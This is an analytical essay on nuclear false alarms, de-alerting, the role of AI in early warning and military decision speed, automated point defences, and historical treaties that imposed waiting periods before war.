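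On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off northern Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Russia in little more than ten minutes. The alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, but within minutes the crews saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to considering a strike.

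Defenders of high alert can point out that people caught all four errors, but those people succeeded because they had a few minutes to check another source or notice that the warning looked odd. Petrov had to judge before the second source could help. None of the four alarms came at the height of a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million such days, the sensor would detect about 99 of about 100 real attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a single warning is real is therefore about 9%, and a government that fired at once on a warning would start a nuclear war by mistake about 91% of the time.

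A second sensor of the same quality changes this greatly, provided that its errors are independent of the first one's.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| No information from either sensor | 0.001% |
| One sensor reports an attack | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 99.9% |
| The second sensor sees nothing | 0.1% |

These figures show the value of waiting for radar results after a satellite warning. A president who decides at minute 10, after the first briefing, may be relying on satellites alone. By minute 15, radar results may have raised the estimated chance of a real attack from 9% to near certainty or reduced it to almost zero.

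Agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack if the same fault can affect both. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second, two matching warnings mean only about a 50% chance of a real attack. In 1979 and 1980 the fault was in the computers that passed on the warnings. A second screen fed by the same computer would have been little help, so the officers had to check the sensors themselves.

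A crisis makes the decision harder. If the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier crisis example, a second sensor that detects nothing still leaves a 9% chance of a real attack, down from 91%.

Waiting does harm only if the attack is real, and the amount of harm depends on what would survive the attack. If the United States waited ten minutes, it might lose most of its land-based missiles. It has about 400 of these, but by common estimates it has more than twice as many warheads on its submarines.

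### Proposals to take missiles off alert

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, a 1997 Scientific American article by Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, proposed physical changes that would prevent a launch within minutes, such as blocking the ignition of missiles in their silos or storing warheads separately. President George H. W. Bush had set a precedent in September 1991 by taking American strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded by standing down about 500 missiles.

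A commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, chaired by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, proposed in 2012 that deployed nuclear weapons should take 24 to 72 hours to prepare for launch. Other critics would leave the missiles as they are but remove launch on warning from the war plans, so a president would wait until warheads had landed before retaliating. This would create no race to restore readiness, because the missiles would still be ready. But an opponent could not see the change, and a frightened president could reverse it immediately.

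Most governments have supported lower nuclear alert levels in non-binding resolutions at the United Nations. The General Assembly first passed a resolution on decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons in 2007, by 139 votes to 3, with the United States, Britain and France opposed. In 2018 about 175 states voted in favour, but Russia had joined the opponents. India's separate annual resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which also calls for de-alerting, has passed in recent years by roughly 120 votes to 50.

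American officials deny that their missiles are on a "hair trigger". In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department argued that the missiles are under constant control and that any order to use them would follow careful deliberation. It also argued that de-alerted land-based missiles would be vulnerable to a first strike and that the United States would have to rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. In the 2022 review, it said that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes the disagreement over whether the United States and Russia merely have the option to launch under attack or in practice depend on it.

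In a defence law for 2019, Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time. The House of Representatives had wanted it to examine reducing the role of launch under attack, but the Senate agreed only to a broader study of how to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) carried out the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, and reported it in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

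They describe three situations in which a prompt launch might help: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can use them, and firing American weapons before they are lost. They accept that haste raises the risk of miscalculation but recommend keeping the option. They would reduce the pressure on presidents by training advisers better, improving warning, developing conventional alternatives and protecting the forces and their communications.

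The reasons Chambers and colleagues give support being able to fire within hours or days better than they support launch on warning. A president could restore deterrence after a limited nuclear strike without deciding before the first warhead lands. A president who had to fire the weapons before losing them would need to decide within minutes, but Chambers and colleagues call the American nuclear posture "highly survivable". They also worry that an attack could cut the president off from the forces, which would be a stronger reason to hurry.

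### The race to restore readiness

The main objection to de-alerting is that, in a crisis, one country could make its missiles ready before the other. Suppose countries A and B have both altered their missiles so that they take 24 hours to make ready. A secretly begins restoring its missiles at midnight, perhaps only as a precaution. B notices at 6 a.m. and starts restoring its own. A is ready at the next midnight, six hours before B, and during those hours only A can fire.

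During those hours A might try to destroy B's missiles, feeling that it has to act before its advantage disappears. B can foresee this and may restore its missiles to alert at the first sign of trouble, or attack A's missile bases with conventional weapons while A is still preparing. Even if neither government wants war, each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

European armies faced a similar problem in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so when Russia began to mobilize, German leaders felt that waiting would ruin their plan. Russian leaders had also feared being caught unprepared. Mobilization took days, but the slow pace did not calm the crisis, because each government worried about finishing late.

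The length of the lead depends on how soon B notices and on how long each side takes to prepare.

| A needs | B needs | B notices after | Time from notice until A is ready | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 6 hours | 66 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 36 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours |

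Slowing both sides gives B more time to ask what A is doing and persuade it to stop. It does not shorten A's lead, but earlier detection does. The most dangerous arrangement is an unequal one, in which B has agreed to changes that take much longer to reverse than A's.

The method of de-alerting also affects how tempting an attack would be. To destroy 400 missiles in separate silos, A would need at least 400 warheads. If B had moved all its warheads to three depots, A might need only a few. Blocking the ignition in each silo would avoid this weakness, because the warheads would remain dispersed.

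De-alerting thus exchanges one risk for another. While missiles are on alert, a false warning can lead to a mistaken launch on any day of the year. Taking them off alert prevents a false warning on a quiet day from causing an immediate launch, but a crisis could then start a race to put them back on alert.

If a serious false alarm reached a president once in ten years with missiles on alert, and one such alarm in 1,000 led to a launch, the risk of mistaken war would be 1 in 10,000 a year. With missiles off alert, if a crisis occurred once in 20 years, half of those crises led to a race to put them back on alert, and one race in 100 ended in a strike, the risk would be higher, at 1 in 4,000 a year. If only one race in 1,000 ended in a strike, the risk would fall to 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the risk with missiles on alert. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which helps explain why the dispute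 has lasted so long.

### Submarines and the value of a lead

Supporters of de-alerting reply that a few hours' lead in re-alerting gives a country little advantage over an opponent whose weapons can survive an attack. Suppose country B has five submarines hidden at sea with 80 warheads each, and country A uses a six-hour lead to destroy every missile B has on land. B can still retaliate with 400 warheads, so A has gained no safety by striking first, and B does not need to re-alert its missiles before A does.

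This reply can work even if the submarines are also off alert. A submarine whose crew needs a day to prepare its missiles is just as hard to find as one that can fire in 15 minutes. B's retaliation would come later, but A could not prevent it. But the reply fails if the crew has to return to port for missing parts, because A could watch the ports.

Not every nuclear state has enough hidden weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. A country with few submarines at sea, or with missiles that are safe only once lorries have carried them out of their garrisons, may lose most of its force in such an attack. Lowering that country's readiness could make a first strike against it more attractive.

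Better sensors could weaken the reply even for countries that now have secure forces. Erskine and Miller write that AI could help an attacker track mobile missiles by combining constant surveillance with fast analysis, and that better ocean sensing could expose submarines. They do not expect AI to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future. But a government might still refuse to take its missiles off alert if it suspects an opponent can find its submarines.

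Hidden submarines are also of little use if nobody can order them to fire. An attack on the capital and the communications network might kill the leaders or cut them off, so Chambers and colleagues want to protect command and communications as well as the weapons.

Finally, A might strike despite expecting retaliation if its leaders believe war is certain, because destroying 400 missiles on the ground would still reduce the damage to A's cities. The reply is therefore strongest when leaders think peace is still possible. Submarines also cannot prevent a launch by a government that wrongly believes it is under attack.

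The case for the United States giving up launch on warning is strong. The country can keep its missiles ready, which avoids a race to put them back on alert, and rely on its submarines if an attack is real. The case for taking every country's missiles physically off alert is weaker because it depends on forces that some countries do not have.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Some specialists hope to gain more time for decisions by using AI instead of lowering alert levels, because software may detect a launch sooner. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish machine learning from older software, which follows rules written by people and has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In 2019, they considered machine learning too immature for such tasks without human control.

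Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of gaining time with machine learning an illusion, because checking a system's warnings could use up the time that the software saves. They give three reasons why officers would have to check. A good average record does not show that a particular warning is correct. Such systems can make mistakes that no person would make, as researchers have shown with inputs designed to fool them. It is also often unclear how a system reached its conclusion, and finding out takes even longer.

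In Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between satellite detection and the first report of confidence. Software that assessed the detection instantly would save at most those three minutes. The president would gain two minutes if officers then spent one minute finding out why the software had raised the alarm, but would lose a minute if they spent four.

The outcome depends on what the software replaces. Officers already have to examine the satellite data, so software that only pointed them to the right part of the image sooner could save time without adding a new check. Amoroso and colleagues' argument is stronger if the software delivers a verdict and officers have to reconstruct the analysis behind it. The argument also depends on officers doing that check. If they trust the software and skip it, the president has more time to decide but one fewer safeguard.

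AI cannot enable ground radars to detect missiles that are still below the horizon. Software that analyses the satellite's data does not provide an independent second report either, because it may repeat the satellite's mistakes. The software could make the 9% in the warning calculation more accurate by recognizing sunlight on clouds, but it could not raise that figure to 99.9% as a separate radar could.

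Chambers and colleagues recommend better "pre-tactical warning", meaning the detection of signs that an opponent is preparing to use nuclear weapons. This might bring the greatest gain, because if software detected such signs two days earlier, advisers could discuss the options without a deadline of minutes. But a false warning at this stage could lead a government to raise its own alert level, which the opponent might see as a real threat.

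The order in which people see evidence could also affect their decisions. In online experiments unrelated to nuclear weapons, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people who saw AI advice before judging for themselves with people who saw it afterwards. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first were quicker but over-relied on it more often. A warning centre could ask officers to judge the data before seeing the software's assessment, but this would lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

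Leaders may also receive advice from more than one AI. Erskine and Miller note that the American intelligence community consists of 18 organizations, which often see one another as rivals and might each use their own AI. A president could then face conflicting assessments with only minutes to choose.

### Experiments on nuclear decisions

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays an American president who learns of incoming missiles and has about 15 minutes to respond. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

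The simulation offers three retaliatory options. Kütt said most participants chose an escalatory one and very few decided not to respond, according to ISPR's *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, which reproduces a Guardian report. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a seminar summary, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security described the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and said the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes.

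Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts and interviews, under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, for other researchers to examine. A 15-minute simulation cannot show whether the same people would have held back with two hours to decide. The participants knew that nobody would die, and they may have chosen retaliation because they were in a hurry, because the aide offered three ways to retaliate, or because they thought a president should respond to an attack.

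In a later survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Weiner found that more people chose not to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they had wanted not to launch but had not thought to reject all the listed strikes.

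Adding a worse option can increase support for a strike. When Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked people whether to strike, more people chose a weapon that would kill 100,000 civilians if they were also offered one that would kill two million. Some people who had refused to strike when they had only two choices now accepted the smaller strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which one option makes another seem acceptable by comparison.

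These surveys did not test a deadline, but they suggest adding "wait for confirmation" and "do not launch" to the options in a president's military briefing. In Blair's timeline, that briefing lasts about a minute. The additions would take only seconds and might prevent a president from overlooking those choices. More time alone might not help if the briefing offered only strikes.

A better test would give similar groups the same warning and vary the time limit and the arrival of a second sensor report. European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted advice. Researchers could use a similar tool to test whether an extra ten minutes changes decisions, and whether people use the time to check the warning or only to choose targets.

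### Human control after the 2026 review conference

Several nuclear powers have promised that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in a document for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The US Defense Department promised in its 2024 nuclear guidance to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller report that 61 states also supported a non-binding statement on human control at a summit on military AI in Seoul that year.

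The American wording requires a person to be involved in the final order and also when software informs a nuclear decision, which would include an AI system for early warning. But none of these commitments sets a minimum time for the person to think, so a president who approved a machine's recommendation after 30 seconds would still be in the loop.

Governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents readers with an imaginary crisis in Estonia and varies whether Vladimir Putin or a computer would decide to launch. In the computer version, AI would fire a nuclear weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The finding, in Payne's summary, is that threats backed by automation may be more credible because they reduce human control. A machine might carry out a threat that a leader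 might hesitate over at the last moment. Automating the launch would also remove the chance for someone like Petrov to doubt a warning.

The 2026 NPT review conference could have turned these separate promises into an agreed statement, but it ended on 22 May without a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes had also worked together to remove more specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

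The drafts had included language on AI in nuclear command and control, but negotiators dropped it before the conference ended, according to InDepthNews, which strongly criticized the outcome. It reported that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. The conference therefore might not have produced a commitment on AI even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute.

Many other states had wanted to address the risks of AI, and Uppsala University (2026) expects talks to continue, including outside the NPT. The next review conference is not due until 2031. Until states agree on firmer commitments, human control of nuclear launch depends on national policies and political promises, which a new government can withdraw.

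## Whether one side can afford to slow down alone

Without a binding agreement, a state that wants slower military decisions has to slow down alone. The usual objection is that if the side that decides faster wins, and rivals refuse to slow down, that state will lose the war. Its restraint will then protect nobody, because the winner will not have adopted it.

### The objection in its supporters' words

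The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tells its leaders in its AI strategy to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" (Department of War, 2026). Its chief AI office must set measures of operational cycle time for seven leading projects, including one on AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The strategy is mainly about adopting AI quickly, for example by fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. But managers who have to report on cycle times every month have a reason to cut human review.

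An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, applies the objection to single decisions. Software can make observing and orienting almost instant, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. The piece argues that in some cyber operations, human review is "the step that ensures we lose", but it would leave most other military decisions to people.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, applies this objection to autonomous weapons in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, based on a talk he gave in June 2026. He asks whether European governments can in good conscience deny their forces such weapons when their adversaries have them. He claims that Russia and China have already fielded them, but does not name any specific weapon.

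Some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that they expect commanders to keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. These writers were speculating, and Kania found no official Chinese strategy for military AI at the time. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in combat. In some Chinese articles that NDU Press (2025) reviewed, writers also doubt that current AI can completely replace people.

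Kania adds that Chinese officers fear falling a generation behind the United States. American and Chinese writers therefore each cite the other country as a reason to hurry. Each side may want to be faster than its rival, or may only want to avoid being slower.

### Two versions of the choice

A simple game shows why that difference matters. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between slow and fast decisions. A side that is fast while the other is slow gains an advantage worth 6, and the slow side loses 10. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage. A fast side also makes more mistakes, such as bombing an ally or starting a war by accident. The table gives A's result when these mistakes subtract 2 and when they subtract 8. B faces the same choice.

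| A's choice | Haste costs 2, B slow | Haste costs 2, B fast | Haste costs 8, B slow | Haste costs 8, B fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fast | +4 | −2 | −2 | −8 |

When the harm from haste is 2, A does better by being fast whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the spending race described earlier. Even a reliable promise from B to slow down would not give A a reason to do the same, because A would then gain 4 by being fast. Against a slow opponent, A would slow down only if the penalty for being fast were more than 4, and someone would have to detect A's haste to impose it.

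When the penalty for haste is 8, A prefers to be slow if B is slow and fast if B is fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides want both to be slow, but each may race for fear of being the only slow one. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will be slow, being slow and being fast both give A an average result of −5. Anything that raises A's confidence above 50%, such as an inspection or a visible change in B's forces, makes being slow the better choice.

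With these numbers, racing is always best if the harm a state suffers from its own haste is below 6, and assurance can help if that harm is between 6 and 10. If it is above 10, a state should slow down even when its rival does not. The choice therefore depends on how much a force's own haste harms it, how much it could gain against a slower opponent, and how much it would lose by being slower itself.

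The Department of War claims that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment." Applied to military decisions, this means that being the slower side is worse than acting hastily. That is true in both versions of the game in the table, so it doesn't settle whether assurance can work. That also depends on whether the United States would still want to be fast if China were slow.

A state can also reduce its loss from being slow without the rival's cooperation. If shelters, backup communications and hidden forces cut that loss from 10 to 7, while the loss from haste stays at 8, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. These defences also leave a faster rival less to gain.

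Haste may harm democracies more than its supporters assume. An article in War on the Rocks calls the argument for matching a rival's pace "incomplete", because restraint helps to hold alliances together and keep public support for a war. A lawful strike that hits the right person can still split a coalition or wreck secret ceasefire talks. It is sensible to count these risks of haste, though nobody has measured how many allies a faster army would lose.

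Assurance also works only if each side prefers to slow down when the other does. If haste lowers A's payoff by 8 but B's by only 2, B will race regardless, and A's best reply is to race as well. Governments may misjudge each other's preferences, since neither can see how bad the other considers a mistake. The payoffs also differ between kinds of decision. A state may need to shoot down missiles quickly but still be able to wait before bombing a warehouse.

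### Ships, tanks and missile defence

Delay is most obviously dangerous when a missile is about to hit a ship. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, explains that close-in defences respond automatically, faster than humans can react. The most widely used is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode, its radar picks up a threat at about 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles (Watts and Bode, 2021, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*).

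Many supersonic anti-ship missiles travel at half a mile to a mile a second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. They would cover the 8 miles between detection and firing in 8 to 16 seconds, so a compulsory ten-second pause would use up most or all of that time. RTX, which makes the Phalanx, claims in *Last line of defense* that one stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the American destroyer USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors on board.

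Other short-range defences work at a similar pace, and those on tanks are much faster. The table combines figures from Watts and Bode with others from SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Many of these figures come from manufacturers or the trade press, so they are only a rough guide.

| System | What it defends | Reported reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Ships | 5–6 seconds |
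| Pantsir-S1 | Sites on land | 4–6 seconds |
| Crotale NG | Sites on land | 6 seconds |
| Rapier | Sites on land | 6 seconds |
| Active protection systems | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Under 1 to 300 milliseconds |

An active protection system detects an incoming anti-tank missile and fires at it, usually with a rocket or a blast of shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from within 10 metres. All 17 models SIPRI examined select and engage projectiles without a human approving each shot, though the crew can switch the system off.

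A reaction time of a few seconds does not always exclude people. Watts and Bode cite a British soldier's account of the Rapier, in which the radar identifies an aircraft as hostile and an operator then engages it. But an operator with six seconds can do little more than aim and fire.

Longer-range missile defence can leave more time for a decision. Russia's S-400 can reportedly hit targets up to 250 kilometres away, a distance that a missile flying at five times the speed of sound would cover in about two and a half minutes. An officer could confirm a warning in that time if the radar detected the missile early, but a low-flying missile might stay hidden behind the horizon until its last seconds. SIPRI expects that crews of systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome decide based on how close the threat is whether to approve each launch or supervise automatic fire.

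### Swarms and cyber defence

Swarms leave little time because many weapons arrive at once. Omand imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with only seconds to control its response to a drone swarm. He gives no measured times, and the time available depends heavily on the drones' speed and how far away the ship detects them. For example, 20 drones detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 30 metres a second would reach the ship in 100 seconds. One person approving each shot would have five seconds per drone, or one second per drone if there were 100.

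That person could instead make one decision for the whole group, such as ordering the guns to fire at every drone that comes within 2 kilometres. This takes a few seconds and still lets someone check that the objects are drones. So even if a swarm makes it impossible to approve each shot, people can still make some decisions during the attack.

In cyber defence, the pressure comes from how quickly attackers use newly published flaws in software. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year around 2021 and to a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. Assuming the trend continues, the tracker projects that the average will fall further in 2026, to one hour, and reach one minute by 2028.

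AI tools can now write a repair for a software flaw and send it to a person for approval. An hour's review uses about 4% of the available time if attacks begin a day after the flaw is disclosed, and all of it if they begin after an hour. There is still a reason to test the repair, because it might crash a hospital's computers or an air-traffic system. A defender could immediately block access to the faulty program and spend the hour testing the permanent repair.

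Cutting an infected computer off from a network mainly affects its owner, who can usually reconnect it later. But attackers often work through other people's machines, so an automatic counter-attack might disable an innocent company's computers or start an exchange of attacks with another state. A government can therefore defend its own networks at machine speed and still require a person to authorize counter-attacks.

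### An exemption for incoming objects

A rule on slowing would need an exemption for defences like these. Campaigners against autonomous weapons already treat them differently. PAX accepts in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that defences against incoming projectiles have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* lists features that have kept such systems limited: they often stay in one place with their operator nearby, and they react only to fixed kinds of target.

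If a rule requiring slower decisions exempted every weapon with a defensive purpose, states would stretch the exemption until the rule covered almost nothing. A government can call an attack on an enemy airfield defensive because aircraft might take off from it, and almost every government at war claims to be defending itself.

An exemption based on the object under attack would be much narrower. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx checks before firing whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the place the gun is defending, and whether its speed falls within set limits. A rule could exempt fire at uncrewed objects in flight that meet such criteria. The normal rule would still cover attacks on the launcher, the airfield or the people who fired, even when the same ship carries them out.

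Some cases would still be difficult. Crews can adjust the Phalanx's speed limits, and newer versions can also fire at helicopters and small boats, which usually carry people. A drone may fly no faster than a light aircraft, so speed alone cannot distinguish the two. The exemption should require a further check on slow objects, such as viewing them through a camera. On land, the defence can also harm bystanders. SIPRI reports that American officials worried that the explosive rounds fired by tank protection systems might injure nearby civilians and friendly troops.

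Accidents happen even when a weapon has a narrow task and a human controls it. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, because the system had locked onto the aircraft instead. According to the review that Watts and Bode cite, the gun was under manual control and an officer gave the order to fire too early. Weapons exempted from delay should therefore keep other safeguards, such as areas where they cannot fire and up-to-date information on civilian flights.

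With those limits on the exemption, most of the rule would still apply, and states with working missile defences would find it easier to accept.

### Whether the faster side wins

The competitive objection assumes that speed wins wars, an assumption usually based on Boyd's OODA loop. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, report that critics, including the military writer Jim Storr, think the loop fits only certain kinds of fighting. In a duel between two aircraft, each pilot makes a series of quick decisions, and the slower one may be shot down. When armies fight in a city, many people at different levels of command decide at the same time, and a bad decision made quickly is not always better than a good one made later. This criticism limits Boyd's claim but does not refute it, because fighting in a city also includes many small duels that the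 quicker side may win.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives an economic reason to doubt that automation will make war fast. In Georgia Tech's summary of the argument, a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about goals and values, and an action. AI makes predictions easy to produce. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of software that can predict rain, though a person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

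Predictions are of little use without good data and clear judgement, so both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Both may be scarce in war, and enemies will try to corrupt the data and confuse the people judging it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty and friction instead of "rapid robotic wars", as their abstract puts it (reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022). The Minab strike fits their argument, because software that prepared targets faster could not make up for a file that was years out of date.

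Not every decision needs more time. The crew of a ship under missile attack has already made the important judgement, to stop the missile, and the ship's radar gives fairly good data on the missile's speed and path, so fast automation suits the task. It is much less suited to a street where fighters mix with residents, because the data are poor and someone has to weigh the harm to civilians.

Omand thinks AI could now do some of this weighing. In 2014 he chaired a commission that thought autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war in ground fighting, but he has since changed his mind. Commanders would tell the software how much weight to give to civilian harm, military gain and uncertainty. People would still make the judgement, but they would make it before the battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about data would still apply.

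The war in Ukraine also shows that fast strikes do not necessarily produce a fast war. Both sides have used drones to find targets and direct artillery fire. Ukraine's GIS Arta software reportedly cut the time needed to assign guns to a target from about 20 minutes to about one. Yet Russian forces took roughly ten months to capture Bakhmut, a city of some 70,000 people before the war, and the front often moved very little for months. Rapid strikes may even have slowed advances, because troops who gathered for an attack could come under fire within minutes. Minefields, trenches and ammunition shortages also slowed the armies.

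This is good evidence that quick strikes are not enough to win, but weaker evidence that an army can do without them. If Ukraine had needed 20 minutes for each artillery strike while Russia needed one, it might have lost much more ground. A state may therefore gain little by being faster than its opponent but lose a lot by being slower. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from being the only fast side exceeds the harm from haste, so a small gain makes the assurance game more likely.

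### People inside fast systems

Hill and Gerras, the US Army War College professors who described how overloaded reviewers take shortcuts, also argue that people inside machine-speed systems make those systems worse. A small delay by one person can disrupt many sensors and weapons that must act together. By the time that person decides, the next recommendation is out of date, and the delays build up. A reviewer who changes the software's settings to gain time may shorten one queue but disrupt another unit that was relying on the decision. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small faults spread through complex, tightly connected systems.

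They question the common belief that people and machines together do better than either alone. French and Lindsay describe experiments that give some reason for doubt. In a flight simulator, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems the aid failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97%. In a small NASA study, three quarters of crews using an automated checklist followed its suggestion to shut down the less damaged of two engines, while a quarter of crews using a paper checklist shut down that engine.

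But these experiments show machines making people less careful. Hill and Gerras need evidence that a person makes the machine perform worse than it would alone, and they cite no measurements of this. The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 could support either conclusion. SIPRI, like Kahn and colleagues, reports that the ship's Aegis system was right and the crew was wrong, so the machine might have done better alone. But French and Lindsay say that the system misidentified the airliner and that nobody in the command crew challenged it.

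Even if Hill and Gerras are right that hurried reviewers add little, an armed force could either remove the reviewers or slow the machine. Suppose software alone picks 5 wrong targets in 100, hurried reviewers reduce this to 4, and reviewers with enough time reduce it to 1. Review adds little in the second case because it is hurried, but someone who compared only the first two figures might conclude that human review is hardly worth having. A fair test would compare all three arrangements on the same targets.

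The right choice then depends partly on whether commanders create the time pressure themselves or it comes from the threat. In the first case, they can slow the software. In the second, people should fix the limits beforehand and supervise. The choice also depends on whether anyone can check the software's answers. A navy can test a defence system by firing practice missiles at it and counting how many it stops, but there is no such test for judgements about civilian harm. People should therefore keep making those judgements, even when the software recognizes vehicles very accurately.

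Armed forces can also speed up some steps without rushing others. In remarks published by CSET, a former Aegis operator who now studies the Maven system calls the term "machine speed" misleading because a military process has many parts. Software could find evidence about a target faster while a soldier keeps enough time to consider it. War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI to argue against each proposed strike. Either could improve a hurried review, but the soldier still needs time to read what the software produces.

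The most difficult targets are both fleeting and close to civilians, like the mobile launcher beside a block of flats in the earlier example. A commander could allow automatic attacks only in areas that civilians have left, and require human approval everywhere else. Some launchers would then escape, and troops or civilians elsewhere might die as a result.

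## How a rule on slowing could be written and checked

States have previously agreed to wait before going to war. In 1913 and 1914, William Jennings Bryan, the US Secretary of State, negotiated treaties that required two countries in a dispute to wait for an inquiry before fighting. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations imposed a similar wait on all League members. These agreements applied to going to war, not to individual strikes, but their drafters faced some of the same problems as anyone writing a rule on military decisions today.

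### Treaties that delayed war

Bryan signed the first treaty, with El Salvador, on 7 August 1913, according to *The Commoner*, his own newspaper. The usual count is about 30 treaties, though the encyclopedia entry *Bryan Treaties* gives 48.

The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) required the two countries to refer any dispute that diplomats failed to settle to a commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two jointly chose the fifth member from a third country. The commission had a year to report, and until it did, neither side could "declare war or begin hostilities". After the report, either country could reject the findings and go to war.

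*The Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a comment published in the American Journal of International Law during the First World War, explains why Bryan's supporters expected the treaties to work. Diplomats would negotiate for some time before the commission's year began, and by the end of that year the two countries "would have cooled off".

But countries can also use a delay to arm. The treaty with El Salvador restricted increases in military programmes during the inquiry, but most governments preferred to leave that clause out. In 1923, 16 American states signed the *Treaty to Avoid or Prevent Conflicts Between the American States ("Gondra Treaty")*, which barred them from mobilizing against each other while a commission investigated. This ban addressed the same danger that the race to restore nuclear readiness poses. The treaty also let one government start the inquiry alone by notifying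 its opponent and a permanent commission.

Governments sent few disputes to Bryan's commissions. *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (United Nations, 1992) records a late example. In 1989 the United States invoked its treaty with Chile over the 1976 murder in Washington of the exiled Chilean politician Orlando Letelier and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Chile agreed to pay compensation without admitting liability, and the commission only had to set the amount, about $2.6 million. The case did not test the waiting period, because neither country was about to attack the other.

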